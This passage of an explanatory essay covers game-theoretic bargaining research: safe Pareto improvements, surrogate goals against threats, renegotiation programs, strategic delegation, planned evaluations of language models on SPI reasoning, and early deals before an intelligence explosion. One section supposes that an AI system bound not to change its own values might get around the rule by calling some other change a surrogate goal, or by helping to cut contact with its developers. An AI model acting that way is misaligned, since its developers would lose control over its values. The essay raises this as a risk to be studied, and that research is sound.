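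The parliaments can improve on this by instructing their commissions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each country. A parliament could enforce the second instruction by paying its commission according to those numbers. The commissions then face the same choice and payoffs as before. The only outcome that changes is when both demand the desert, because there is no war and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

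The commissions must keep treating a clash as a disaster. If they valued it at 1, demanding would always be the better choice, so both would demand. Each country would then get 1, and a country that would have got 2 under the original instructions would be worse off.

To prove their theorem, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions ignore any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. They also assume that the commissions play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The second assumption can fail if labels matter, for instance because a commission takes a demand less seriously when there is no army behind it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the description of the game should include any context that affects play. The theorem then still holds, but it applies to fewer real disputes.

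The parliaments do not need to know how likely war is. If the commissions played the randomised equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time. War would follow in one case in 16, and the SPI would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Each parliament must also make its instructions depend on the other's, since an unarmed country would be easy to invade. Aliceland's commission follows the new instructions only if Bobbesia's has matching ones. Otherwise, it demands the desert and backs the demand with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that parties can adopt any SPI in a program equilibrium if the original way of playing gives each party at least its individually rational minimum.

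However, requiring that an agreement never leave either party worse off can rule out agreements that both expect to benefit from. In another of their examples, the representatives get 4 for one party and 0 for the other, although 3 for each is available. If each party is equally likely to get the 4, each expects 2 and would prefer a guaranteed 3. But agreeing to 3 each leaves whichever party would have got 4 worse off, so the agreement is not an SPI, and no SPI gives both parties an average of 3. Parties who can predict and agree on how they would otherwise fare may do better with an ordinary contract.

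*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to outsiders choosing which of two games other people will play. For example, someone designing a negotiating procedure could sometimes show that one procedure is better than another without predicting the result of either.

### Surrogate goals

The same idea can protect a party from threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent gives its successor to draw threats away from what the agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the added goal to a "honeypot".

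Suppose Bob demands 40 from Ann and threatens to wreck her factory if she refuses. Wrecking it would cost her 100 and him 10. Ann hands the negotiation to an AI system she designed to care as much about a worthless statue as about the factory. Smashing the statue would cost Bob 9 and Ann nothing. The table shows Ann's and Bob's average payoffs from a threat, depending on how often the system gives in. The numbers are invented.

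| Bob's threat | System gives in | Bob's average | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 70% | 25.0 | −58 |
| Statue | 70% | 25.3 | −28 |
| Statue | 60% | 20.4 | −24 |
| Statue | 80% | 30.2 | −32 |

When Bob threatens the factory, he receives 40 in 70% of cases and spends 10 in the other 30%, for an average gain of 25. Threatening the statue instead saves him 0.3 on average, so he switches. Ann still pays him as often as before, but she no longer loses her factory when the system refuses.

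If the system gave in to threats against the statue only 60% of the time, Bob would go back to threatening the factory. If it gave in 80% of the time, he would choose the statue, but making threats would become more profitable. Suppose he had to spend 28 preparing before he could make any threat. He would not threaten the factory for an average gain of 25, but he would threaten the statue for an average gain of 30.2, and Ann would lose 32 on average instead of nothing. The system should therefore concede exactly as often as it would to an equally credible threat against the factory.

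DiGiovanni's agenda calls this property concession equivalence and notes that a party can have it without acquiring a new goal, since only its responses to threats have to change. The threatener must lose slightly less by carrying out the substitute threat than the original one, or it has no reason to prefer the substitute. A larger difference can compensate a threatener who doubts that the target will respond to both threats in the same way.

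Too large a saving weakens the target's position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates this effect with the Nash bargaining solution. If a fully credible threat would cost the target *T* and the threatener *C*, the payment *R* that maximises (*T* − *R*)(*C* + *R*) is

*R* = (*T* − *C*)/2.

If *T* is 100, the payment is 45 when *C* is 10, 45.5 when *C* is 9, and 50 when carrying out the threat costs nothing.

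To choose a suitable surrogate, the target also needs information it may lack. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a main obstacle, because either side may misjudge how attractive the two threats are. If smashing the statue would really cost Bob 12, threatening it would earn him only 24.4, and he would threaten the factory instead.

### A contest without the doomsday device

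Parties can also write the less destructive form of conflict into their programs. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. Ann's system demands a 50% share for her values. Bob's system demands 80% for his and will set off a doomsday device if Ann's system refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so under these original programs Bob's system sets off the device.

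Each side can turn its original program into a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. If the other program does not renegotiate, follow the original program.
2. If it does, still make the original demand.
3. If the demands clash, propose an outcome that is better for both sides than the one the original programs would produce. Carry it out if the other program proposes the same outcome, and otherwise do what the original program would have done.

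Here both programs propose that each side try to take control without using the device. Suppose the device reduces each side's payoff by 100, while the contest without it is worth 15 to Ann and 25 to Bob.

| | Bob's original program | Bob's renegotiation program |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's original program** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |
| **Ann's renegotiation program** | −100, −100 | 15, 25 |

Neither Ann nor Bob loses by switching to renegotiation, and both gain if both switch. They don't have to settle whether 50% or 80% is the fair demand. But they still waste much of what they could have had. If a share of 1% is worth 1 unit, Bob's proposal would have given Ann 20 units and Bob 80.

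The table holds Bob's demand fixed, but he might demand more if conflict is less destructive. Suppose he is choosing between asking for 50%, which Ann would certainly accept, and 80%, which she might refuse. If refusal means doomsday, asking for 80% is worthwhile only if he thinks she is more than 83% likely to accept. If refusal means a contest worth 25 to him, a chance above 45% is enough. If he thinks the chance is 60%, he would ask for 50% under the original programs but 80% under renegotiation. If Ann then refuses, she gets 15 instead of 50.

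Ann therefore has good reason to renegotiate only if Bob demands no more than he would have without the prospect of renegotiation. She can read his program to check that it makes the same demand whether or not hers renegotiates, but she cannot tell from the program alone whether he chose 80% because he expected renegotiation to protect him.

### How much renegotiation guarantees

DiGiovanni and colleagues study when parties would choose to renegotiate out of self-interest, even if their beliefs about each other are wrong. They prove that if a party is certain that others won't punish it for renegotiating, it expects to do at least as well with a renegotiating version of whatever program it would otherwise submit.

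The two programs still have to propose the same fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues make this easier with conditional set-valued renegotiation, in which each program lists all the fallbacks it would accept. The list may depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both parties. The parties need not bargain over the rule, because each can leave outcomes it dislikes off its list.

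In the game of Chicken from the first section, Ann and Bob get nothing if both hold out for 80, and either one gets 20 by conceding to the other's demand. Ann can list every fallback that gives Bob exactly 20 and herself between 20 and 80, and Bob can do the reverse. The only fallback on both lists gives each of them 20. The programs could produce this result with a lottery that gives an even split 40% of the time and nothing otherwise.

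Ann risks little by submitting this list. It never gives Bob more than he would get by conceding, so it does not reward him for holding out. She can also still get 80 if his list allows it. If she added an even split, he would have a reason to remove the outcomes that are better for her from his own list. Her list must depend on his program because a fallback that keeps talks from failing with one kind of opponent might replace a better outcome with another kind.

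When all parties extend their lists in this way, each gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome it likes least. In a two-party bargain, neither does worse than if it had conceded fully. Macé and colleagues conclude that two powers would avoid mutual annihilation if both would rather give in to any demand than face it. But if Ann and Bob can divide 100 units in any way, the guarantee doesn't help them, because a party that concedes fully gets nothing, which is no better than an impasse.

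Renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this, even over many rounds. Suppose Ann and Bob start from 20 each and must agree on some improvement in every round. If each believes that the other will probably let them have nearly 80 in the last round, both will offer as little as possible until then and finish only slightly above 20. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any margin above the bound, some beliefs consistent with their assumptions lead to an outcome within that margin. Parties with more accurate beliefs could do much better.

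The positive result depends on two assumptions about beliefs:

- Ann is certain that if Bob's program does not renegotiate with hers, it will treat her renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated her original one.
- She is certain that if she adds only the fallbacks described above, the only changes Bob would make in response are additions of the same kind.

These assumptions are plausible if Bob would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. The proof also requires the parties to commit independently, know each other's payoffs and be able to verify each other's programs. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need independent commitments, but this needs a more precise check.

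The agenda also raises two doubts about the belief assumptions. First, Bob might fear that examining Ann's program in detail would expose him to exploitation, so he might base his demand on whether she uses SPIs at all, and demand more if she does. Second, the published algorithm offers the fallback to any program of the same type, even one that has become more aggressive in renegotiation, so an opponent risks little by becoming more aggressive. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed it formally.

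### Disagreeing over which SPI to use

The parties may have several SPIs to choose from and disagree about which is best. In the territorial dispute, Ann might accept only the lottery that gives her a 60% chance, while Bob insists on a fair coin toss. Either would be better for both than war, but if neither gives way, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They illustrate it by adding an action to the Demand Game. If both countries choose this action, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. Aliceland prefers the SPI that uses the new action, and Bobbesia prefers the original one.

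They reply that a party can benefit from SPIs without winning this argument. It can accept whichever SPI the other side demands, as long as that SPI can't be safely improved further. In disputes like the Demand Game, every such SPI removes the war, so even the party that gives way is better off.

Bob can exploit a compliant Ann by choosing the SPI that favours him most, just as an opponent could exploit the previous section's yielding program by demanding 90. But her loss is limited, because any SPI leaves her at least as well off as her original strategy would have. DiGiovanni and colleagues' lists are another partial solution, since they secure the payoff from full concession without requiring Ann to accept whatever SPI Bob demands.

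### The justification gap

An SPI may improve on the parties' original strategies and still not be the best choice for either of them. In the Demand Game, the SPI is better for both countries than letting their commissions play the original game. But suppose Aliceland's parliament is confident that Bobbesia would yield if Aliceland bound its commission to demand the desert with an army. That instruction would earn Aliceland 2, while the SPI might earn it only 1 on average. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs, because comparing an SPI with one default doesn't show how it compares with the other options.

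DiGiovanni's agenda suggests closing the gap with a change that improves on any original strategies, including those in which the commissions don't play the original game. Renegotiation programs are meant to do this. If Aliceland prefers to bind its commission to an armed demand, it can use that instruction as its original program and add a fallback in case Bobbesia doesn't yield. Aliceland still benefits from the threat if Bobbesia yields, and the fallback lets both countries avoid war if Bobbesia doesn't.

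This is a good reply if adding the fallback doesn't change what Bobbesia demands. If Bobbesia would have yielded only from fear of war, the fallback may encourage it to resist, in which case Aliceland is better off without the fallback. The reply therefore depends on others not bargaining harder in response to renegotiation. Oesterheld has also considered splitting the decision in two, so that a party first adopts a surrogate goal and only then decides whether to make other commitments.

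### Settling a dispute through a substitute game

An instruction to a representative to treat a harmless clash as a disaster is credible only if the other side can see how the representative makes decisions. Showing how decisions are made is especially hard when the parties decide for themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes an alternative that requires only promises that others can later check were kept. The parties first promise what they will do in the real dispute after each combination of moves in a substitute game, or token game. They then write their token-game moves on paper and reveal them at the same time.

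In their example, two countries claim a newly navigable seaway, and each can send its navy or merely announce its claim. A country that alone claims the whole seaway suffers from international outrage, so by default both claim only the disputed part. The first payoff in the middle row belongs to the country that sends its navy:

| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
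| **One sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Both send navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2 in the token game. The paper prints −5.5 in the last case, but its formula gives −4. Because the formula preserves the order of the payoffs and the relative sizes of the differences between them, the countries should play the token game as they would play the original. If they randomise as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from about 1.5 to 2.9.

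The countries produce the new payoffs with lotteries over outcomes of the real dispute. If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other loses 1. A lottery that gives the first country this advantage two thirds of the time, and the second country the other third, is worth 5 to the first and 2 to the second. After a clash in the token game, they go to war half the time and settle peacefully otherwise. They can't replace the war entirely, as Aliceland and Bobbesia did, because a harmless clash would encourage both to send their navies.

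This method does not help Ann and Bob in Chicken. The 80/20 and 20/80 splits are already efficient, so a token game can be safe for both only if it leaves them unchanged. If each of Ann's payoffs *v* becomes *mv* + *b*, then 80*m* + *b* must equal 80 and 20*m* + *b* must equal 20. The only solution is *m* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the impasse payoff also stays at zero. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the parties in a two-party game might reach two different payoff pairs that are already efficient, no token game that preserves the original structure is an SPI. The parties could replace only the impasse if they could prove what they would have done in the original game, but they rarely can.

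Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get around this limit by bringing in an outsider. Ann and Bob promise that if both hold out in the token game, they will actually divide the 100 units, but each will pay their share to whoever holds a certain contract. Each still ends up with nothing when both hold out, so their incentives do not change. Before playing, they sell the contract to the outsider and split the price. In the randomised equilibrium both hold out 36% of the time, so the contract is worth 36 units. If the outsider pays that much, Ann and Bob receive 18 each, and their average payoff rises from 32 to 50, the same as from an even split.

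Even if a cautious buyer pays only 10, each party gains 5 units. But the parties must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. Because the buyer profits from a clash, the buyer must have no influence on how the parties play. The price must also stay hidden until the parties have finished, so that neither can infer from it what the other will do. If nobody is willing to price the contract, two unrelated pairs of bargainers can exchange contracts.

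Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested other extensions on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Using token games produced SPIs more often, and larger ones, when the parties could pay each other or commit to destroying some of their own gains. Payments helped most, but they also tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, because every payment increases one party's gain and reduces the other's.

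## How earlier choices bind successors and deter counterparts

Renegotiation programs and surrogate goals help only if the parties are still able and willing to adopt them when a dispute arises. That may depend on earlier choices. A government may negotiate through a minister it appointed years before, and a company through an AI system whose goals an earlier system helped to shape. Whoever appoints or instructs such successors limits what they can agree to, and may also change what the other side is willing to offer.

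### Sending a delegate who wants the deal less

Schelling's buyer limits the price that his agent may pay. A party can gain a similar advantage by giving its delegate full discretion but choosing one who cares less about reaching an agreement. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, studies two countries that each have one unit of resources. They divide it between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both countries, such as lower carbon emissions. If Ann's country puts *x* into the public good and Bob's puts in *y*, a citizen of Ann's country gets

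*x* + *y* + *θ* ln(1 − *x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *θ* measures how much the citizen values the private good. Ann and Bob lead the two countries, and each has a *θ* of 0.2. Without talks, each country puts in 0.8 and each leader gets 1.278. If the leaders negotiate in person, each country puts in 0.9 and each leader gets 1.340.

Now suppose Ann sends a delegate with a *θ* of 0.5 and lets him set her country's contribution if the talks fail. He would put in only 0.5, so Bob has much more to lose from failure. Segendorff uses the Nash bargaining solution to predict the agreement. In this case it has Ann's country put in about 0.69 and Bob's about 0.92. Ann's payoff rises to 1.380 and Bob's falls to 1.099. Bob has the same option:

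| | Bob negotiates in person | Bob sends a tough delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann negotiates in person** | 1.340, 1.340 | 1.099, 1.380 |
| **Ann sends a tough delegate** | 1.380, 1.099 | 1.223, 1.223 |

Each leader does better with a tough delegate, whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both end up with 1.223, less than they would get with no talks.

The delegates will not agree to 0.9 each, although both leaders would prefer it, because the delegates value that agreement at 0.649 and a breakdown at 0.653. This is incentive lock-out, since the agreement is still available but the delegates who would have to sign it no longer want it. The leaders could send new delegates, but Segendorff assumes that everyone knows this would cost too much.

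The harm is smaller if each leader keeps control of what happens when talks fail. In equilibrium, they choose delegates with a *θ* of 0.28 and get 1.327 each, which is better than having no talks. But in another of Segendorff's essays, where leaders can also choose how much authority to give their delegates, they give them full authority.

Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, had already found that when both parties choose their negotiators strategically, one may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. However, Segendorff cites a 1991 result by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai that if parties can pay their delegates according to the outcome, suitable contracts can make any cooperative outcome the only equilibrium. The leaders in Segendorff's model can't do this because their delegates receive a fixed wage, as politicians usually do.

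### Reluctant delegates and the unanimity rule

The voting rule also affects which delegates the parties send. In *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, Harstad (2010) argues that a reluctant delegate negotiates better terms, while an enthusiastic one is more likely to join the majority coalition. Under unanimity no party can be left out of the coalition, so the parties have no reason to send an enthusiast.

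Suppose a joint project is worth 30 each to Ann and Bob, and their delegates arrange a payment so that both delegates gain equally. If Ann's delegate values the project at only 10, the delegates have 40 to share, so Bob's side pays Ann's side 10. Ann ends up with 40 and Bob with 20. If Bob sends an equally reluctant delegate, neither side pays the other and the project still goes ahead. But Ann and Bob choose their delegates before they know which projects will arise. If the next project is worth only 15 to each of them, the two delegates will reject it because they value it at 20 less than Ann and Bob do.

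An earlier draft, *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad 2008), shows that unanimity would select exactly the right projects in this model if the parties voted in person, but that a less demanding rule is better when they delegate strategically. Under unanimity, the delegates reject worthwhile projects outright, which is a separate problem from the delay in Miettinen and Vanberg's model.

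Harstad suggests that this may explain why the Council of the European Union, which often needs unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for blocking changes that the Commission and the Parliament favour. The example is only suggestive, since national ministers may have other reasons to resist. Their domestic duties may also limit the problem, because a government that appoints a reluctant minister to gain leverage abroad must accept that minister's decisions at home.

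Side payments let the delegates above share the gains equally, but they also make reluctance profitable. *Do Side Payments Help?* (Harstad 2008) concludes that similar parties can be better off without side payments if projects tend to be valuable but their exact value is uncertain.

### Three reasons to stay out of an SPI

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, applied similar reasoning to SPIs in April 2026. In the group's agenda, DiGiovanni argues that AI developers or early AI systems might make choices that prevent later systems from using an SPI or deter others from joining one. Even when every party could use an SPI, Ann may decline for any of three reasons:

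1. Bob may join and demand more, because conflict would now cost him less.
2. Bob may stay out and demand more, because he has learned that Ann uses SPIs.
3. Bob may insist on a different SPI from the one Ann wants.

One partial remedy for these risks, discussed in the previous section, is for Ann to join only if Bob does not raise his demand, but this condition does not constrain Bob if he stays out.

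To apply her condition, Ann must be able to check what Bob's system would have demanded if she had refused the SPI. A developer could therefore cause incentive lock-out without aggressive intent, by building a system whose behaviour in other circumstances nobody can verify. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this problem. If Bob gives his system a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, Ann may only need to verify that its goals have changed. Whether this would be enough is an open question.

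The order of moves may matter too. The existing proofs assume that the parties commit independently. If an SPI is harder to agree on when one party commits first, a party that waits for the other's commitment could lose the chance to agree on one.

### Demands that depend on the other side joining

An SPI may leave Bob's original demand unchanged and still influence which demand he chooses in the first place. DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that Ann might require Bob to meet before she joins:

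- **Participation independence:** Bob's demand is the same as it would have been if Ann had not joined the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** Bob's demand is the same as it would have been if he had known, before choosing it, that Ann would not join.

Both conditions also require that the SPI itself not change the demand in Bob's original strategy. DiGiovanni regards the definitions and the second term as provisional.

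The agenda gives the example of an agent that demands 60 whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded 50 if it had known the other side would stay out. Suppose Bob is this agent and Ann demands 50. An impasse is worth nothing, and the SPI replaces it with a fallback worth 20 to each.

| | Bob demands | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann joins** | 60 | 20 |
| **Ann stays out, which Bob did not foresee** | 60 | 0 |
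| **Ann stays out, which Bob knew in advance** | 50 | 50 |

Bob satisfies participation independence, because he demands 60 in both of the first two rows, but he violates foreknowledge independence, because he demands only 50 in the last row. Once he has set his demand, Ann gains 20 by joining. But she would have got 50 if he had never expected her to join. This gives her a reason to rule out SPIs early and publicly, which would leave her with no fallback if their demands still clashed.

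If the parties choose their renegotiation programs independently, participation independence follows, because Bob cannot react to a choice he has not seen. Foreknowledge independence may still fail, because he can act on what he expects Ann to do.

DiGiovanni leaves open which of the two conditions parties would insist on. Participation independence is simple to justify, because joining leaves Ann's bargaining position no worse than refusing would. The argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it would prevent an SPI from causing an impasse with a party that never uses SPIs. Suppose a developer gives its system an SPI without this condition, and the system demands 60 because it is counting on the fallback. If its opponent demands 50 and does not use SPIs, they reach an impasse that a demand of 50 would have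 avoided.

### Why surrogate goals may have to come first

In the previous section, Ann designed an AI system to care as much about a worthless statue as about her factory, so that Bob would threaten the statue instead. The timing of this choice matters if she also has to decide how much the system will demand from Bob.

Suppose a tougher demand would gain Ann 10 on average but make Bob 20 percentage points more likely to carry out his threat. If he would wreck the factory, which is worth 100 to her, she would lose 20 on average from the added risk, so she rejects the tougher demand. If she expects him to smash the statue instead, the added risk does her no harm, so she binds the system to the tougher demand and then adds the surrogate goal. Bob now gets worse terms and has to carry out his threat more often. He would have done better to announce beforehand that he would ignore the statue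 and threaten only the factory, since Ann would then have kept her demand modest.

If the system acquires the surrogate goal before it sets the demand, it counts losing the statue as a loss of 100. It therefore rejects the tougher demand, as Ann would have with her factory at risk. For this reason, DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals "arguably only work" if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

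This requirement is stronger if the other side insists on foreknowledge independence. Ann's tougher demand can satisfy participation independence, because she would have made it whether or not Bob switched to the statue. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because she would have demanded less if she had known he would not switch.

In practice, it is hard to say what counts as coming first. The agenda quotes Oesterheld's concern about someone who plans to let an AI system manage their resources in 20 years. If that person expects the system to have a surrogate goal, they may make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train AI systems. Adopting the surrogate goal earlier would leave less time for this, but the parties would have to choose it when they know less about future threats.

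A partial commitment might ease the conflict. In the model of AI bargaining discussed in the section on timing, DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that leaves its remaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal. The successor can wait until it knows more before setting its demands, and will then treat threats to the surrogate goal as real.

Developers would also have to build such a successor reliably. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents based on language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. The threatener could then burn its own money instead of spending it to hurt the person the agent represents. They compared four methods based on prompting, further training, or scaffolding, which is software that controls how the model handles a task.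 Scaffolding worked best, and further training also outperformed simple prompting. Merely telling a model to adopt a surrogate goal may therefore not make it treat both kinds of threat equally, as the idea requires.

### A rule that an AI system cannot change

Implementation lock-out leaves a successor unable to carry out an SPI even if it and every other party would like to. In DiGiovanni's example, developers strictly prohibit their AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give approval, the system can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. Likewise, the buyer's agent cannot pay more than $16,000 while the directors are unable to meet.

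The rule has a good purpose, because a system that can change its own values might come to pursue something its developers never wanted, and might make the change before they notice. DiGiovanni accepts this purpose but proposes an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the system cannot possibly check in with humans. The agenda argues that this exception would preserve the option of adopting surrogate goals at minimal risk.

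That may understate the risk, because the system would have to decide whether both conditions hold. A system that wanted to escape the rule could describe some other change as a surrogate goal, or help cause the loss of contact. An opponent might also cut the system's communications to make it open to new goals. The exception is narrow if the system is honest and judges well, but the developers imposed the rule partly because they could not be sure of that.

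The exception may also come too late. If surrogate goals have to precede other bargaining commitments, a system that adopts one only after losing contact with its developers in a war will probably have made many such commitments already. The developers would do better to examine and approve a specific surrogate goal in advance. They would keep control over the system's values, and the goal would already be in place if they later became unreachable. But they would have to choose it before knowing exactly what threats the system will face.

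Changing how the system responds to threats might avoid the problem altogether. As the previous section noted, an agent can treat two threats alike without acquiring a new goal. Developers could therefore forbid changes to the system's values and still let it respond to a substitute threat as it would to the original. They would have to word the rule carefully, because a broad ban on changes to the system's behaviour would also forbid this change.

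DiGiovanni plans to collect more such scenarios and turn them into a checklist for developers and AI systems. But according to the agenda, a checklist may not be the right tool if most of the danger comes from races to commit, which are hard to influence, or from ignorance of SPIs.

### Testing language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk also wants to find out whether current models make or recommend commitments that rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni's agenda describes tests for two kinds of failure. In the first, a model endorses such a commitment or fails to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable. In the second, it reasons badly, for example by misunderstanding what an SPI is, treating a disputed question as settled, or making a high-stakes decision without looking into alternatives when it has the time and tools to do so.

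The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other models. Later tests could use more realistic settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. DiGiovanni describes a workflow for this research and a rough standard for clear failures in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026).

Clear failures are hard to identify because a model may have good reasons to reject an SPI. If the model represents Ann in the example above, and Bob has raised his demand to 60 because he expects her to join, refusing could be sensible. But it would be a mistake to refuse because it wrongly believes an SPI obliges Ann to accept Bob's terms. The planned tests therefore have to examine the model's reasoning as well as its choice.

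The agenda links to a preliminary example but gives no figures on how often models fail. DiGiovanni reports from experience that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. This evidence is informal and dates from April 2026, so newer models may do better. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how far the results will apply to future systems.

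### Whether to intervene

DiGiovanni thinks that if SPIs are good for everyone, sufficiently capable AI systems will probably use them without special effort by developers, but that this is not certain enough to rely on. General progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar forms of bargaining. A capable system may also inherit commitments from a less capable one, or from people who knew nothing about SPIs. Better reasoning would help the system understand what it had lost, but would not release it from an irrevocable commitment.

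An agent's views on how to make decisions may also persist. DiGiovanni's agenda suggests that agents do not automatically correct such views, so later systems' willingness to use SPIs could depend on the attitudes of the people and systems that came before them, even if nobody has made a binding commitment.

The doubt is strongest for mistakes that a later system could easily reverse. If a developer's policy simply doesn't mention SPIs, a capable system can still consider them when needed. The case for acting early is stronger when the policy prohibits SPIs or when other parties have already responded to it. For instance, if Bob has irrevocably bound his system to ignore surrogate goals because Ann's developers seemed likely to exploit them, his system will stay bound even if Ann's developers later change their policy.

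DiGiovanni warns that attempts to prevent lock-out might have large, unintended effects on how a model bargains. For example, a model that has learned to avoid irreversible commitments might also put off adopting a surrogate goal until it is too late, or reject a treaty that would benefit both sides. Because of this risk, DiGiovanni proposes targeting narrow failures of reasoning rather than bargaining behaviour in general.

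### Agreements that are possible only early

Some agreements depend on temporary uncertainty. For example, Ann and Bob can agree to share 100 units only while neither knows who will control them. Forethought applies this reasoning to the period before an intelligence explosion. During the explosion, AI systems would rapidly accelerate technological progress, and one power might gain a large enough lead to take nearly everything.

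In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one country will end up with 10,000 and the other with 1, with even odds of either outcome. If each values resources by their logarithm, so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100. An agreement to share equally would give each 5,000.

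The gain from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. The table below uses the same assumptions with other odds. The last column shows how much is left to divide after each side gets the least it would accept.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
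| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split only while neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning, and no deal can benefit both once the winner is certain.

Early uncertainty does not determine the terms, however. At even odds, every split from 100/9,900 to 9,900/100 is better for both sides than the gamble. Each side could therefore commit to demanding 9,000 and leave the other to concede, but if both did so, they would lose the deal. The case for agreeing early therefore does not extend to making unilateral demands. Two sides that sign a treaty can also replace it together when they find something better for both, whereas one side's irrevocable demand can block any agreement that gives that side less.

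Keeping the agreement may be harder than reaching it. Once one side is confident it could take almost everything by breaking the deal, it has little to fear from sanctions or a damaged reputation. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. Forethought considers several remedies. The two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, as long as they can observe each other and no single violation would be decisive. They could also build a jointly controlled enforcer, or install AI systems that enforce the terms even against the side that built them. Forethought is unsure whether any of these would work but is more hopeful than not.

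An AI system that enforces a treaty against its own builder is a commitment that binds successors. If the treaty contains a mistake, the system may prevent a later government from correcting it, which would be implementation lock-out. A safer design would let the two sides change the terms only by mutual consent.

The parties could also agree for a limited time and negotiate again later. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years and may have been possible only because of that provision. But if one side has become much stronger by then, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the weaker side will lose much of the protection that made the early deal attractive. Both sides may also race to be stronger when the old terms expire.

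Some people will make early deals they would have rejected after more thought. Forethought cites the Russian privatisation of the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

Forethought therefore proposes safeguards for private deals about future wealth. People might have to show that they understand a deal before signing it, or an agreed AI model might later cancel deals that were unreasonable given what was known at the time. Cancellation is hard to get right because anyone who loses from a deal has a reason to claim that it was unreasonable from the start. A simpler safeguard is to limit how much anyone can commit, for example to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. People could then make some of the deals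 that depend on early uncertainty and keep the rest of their claim until they know more.
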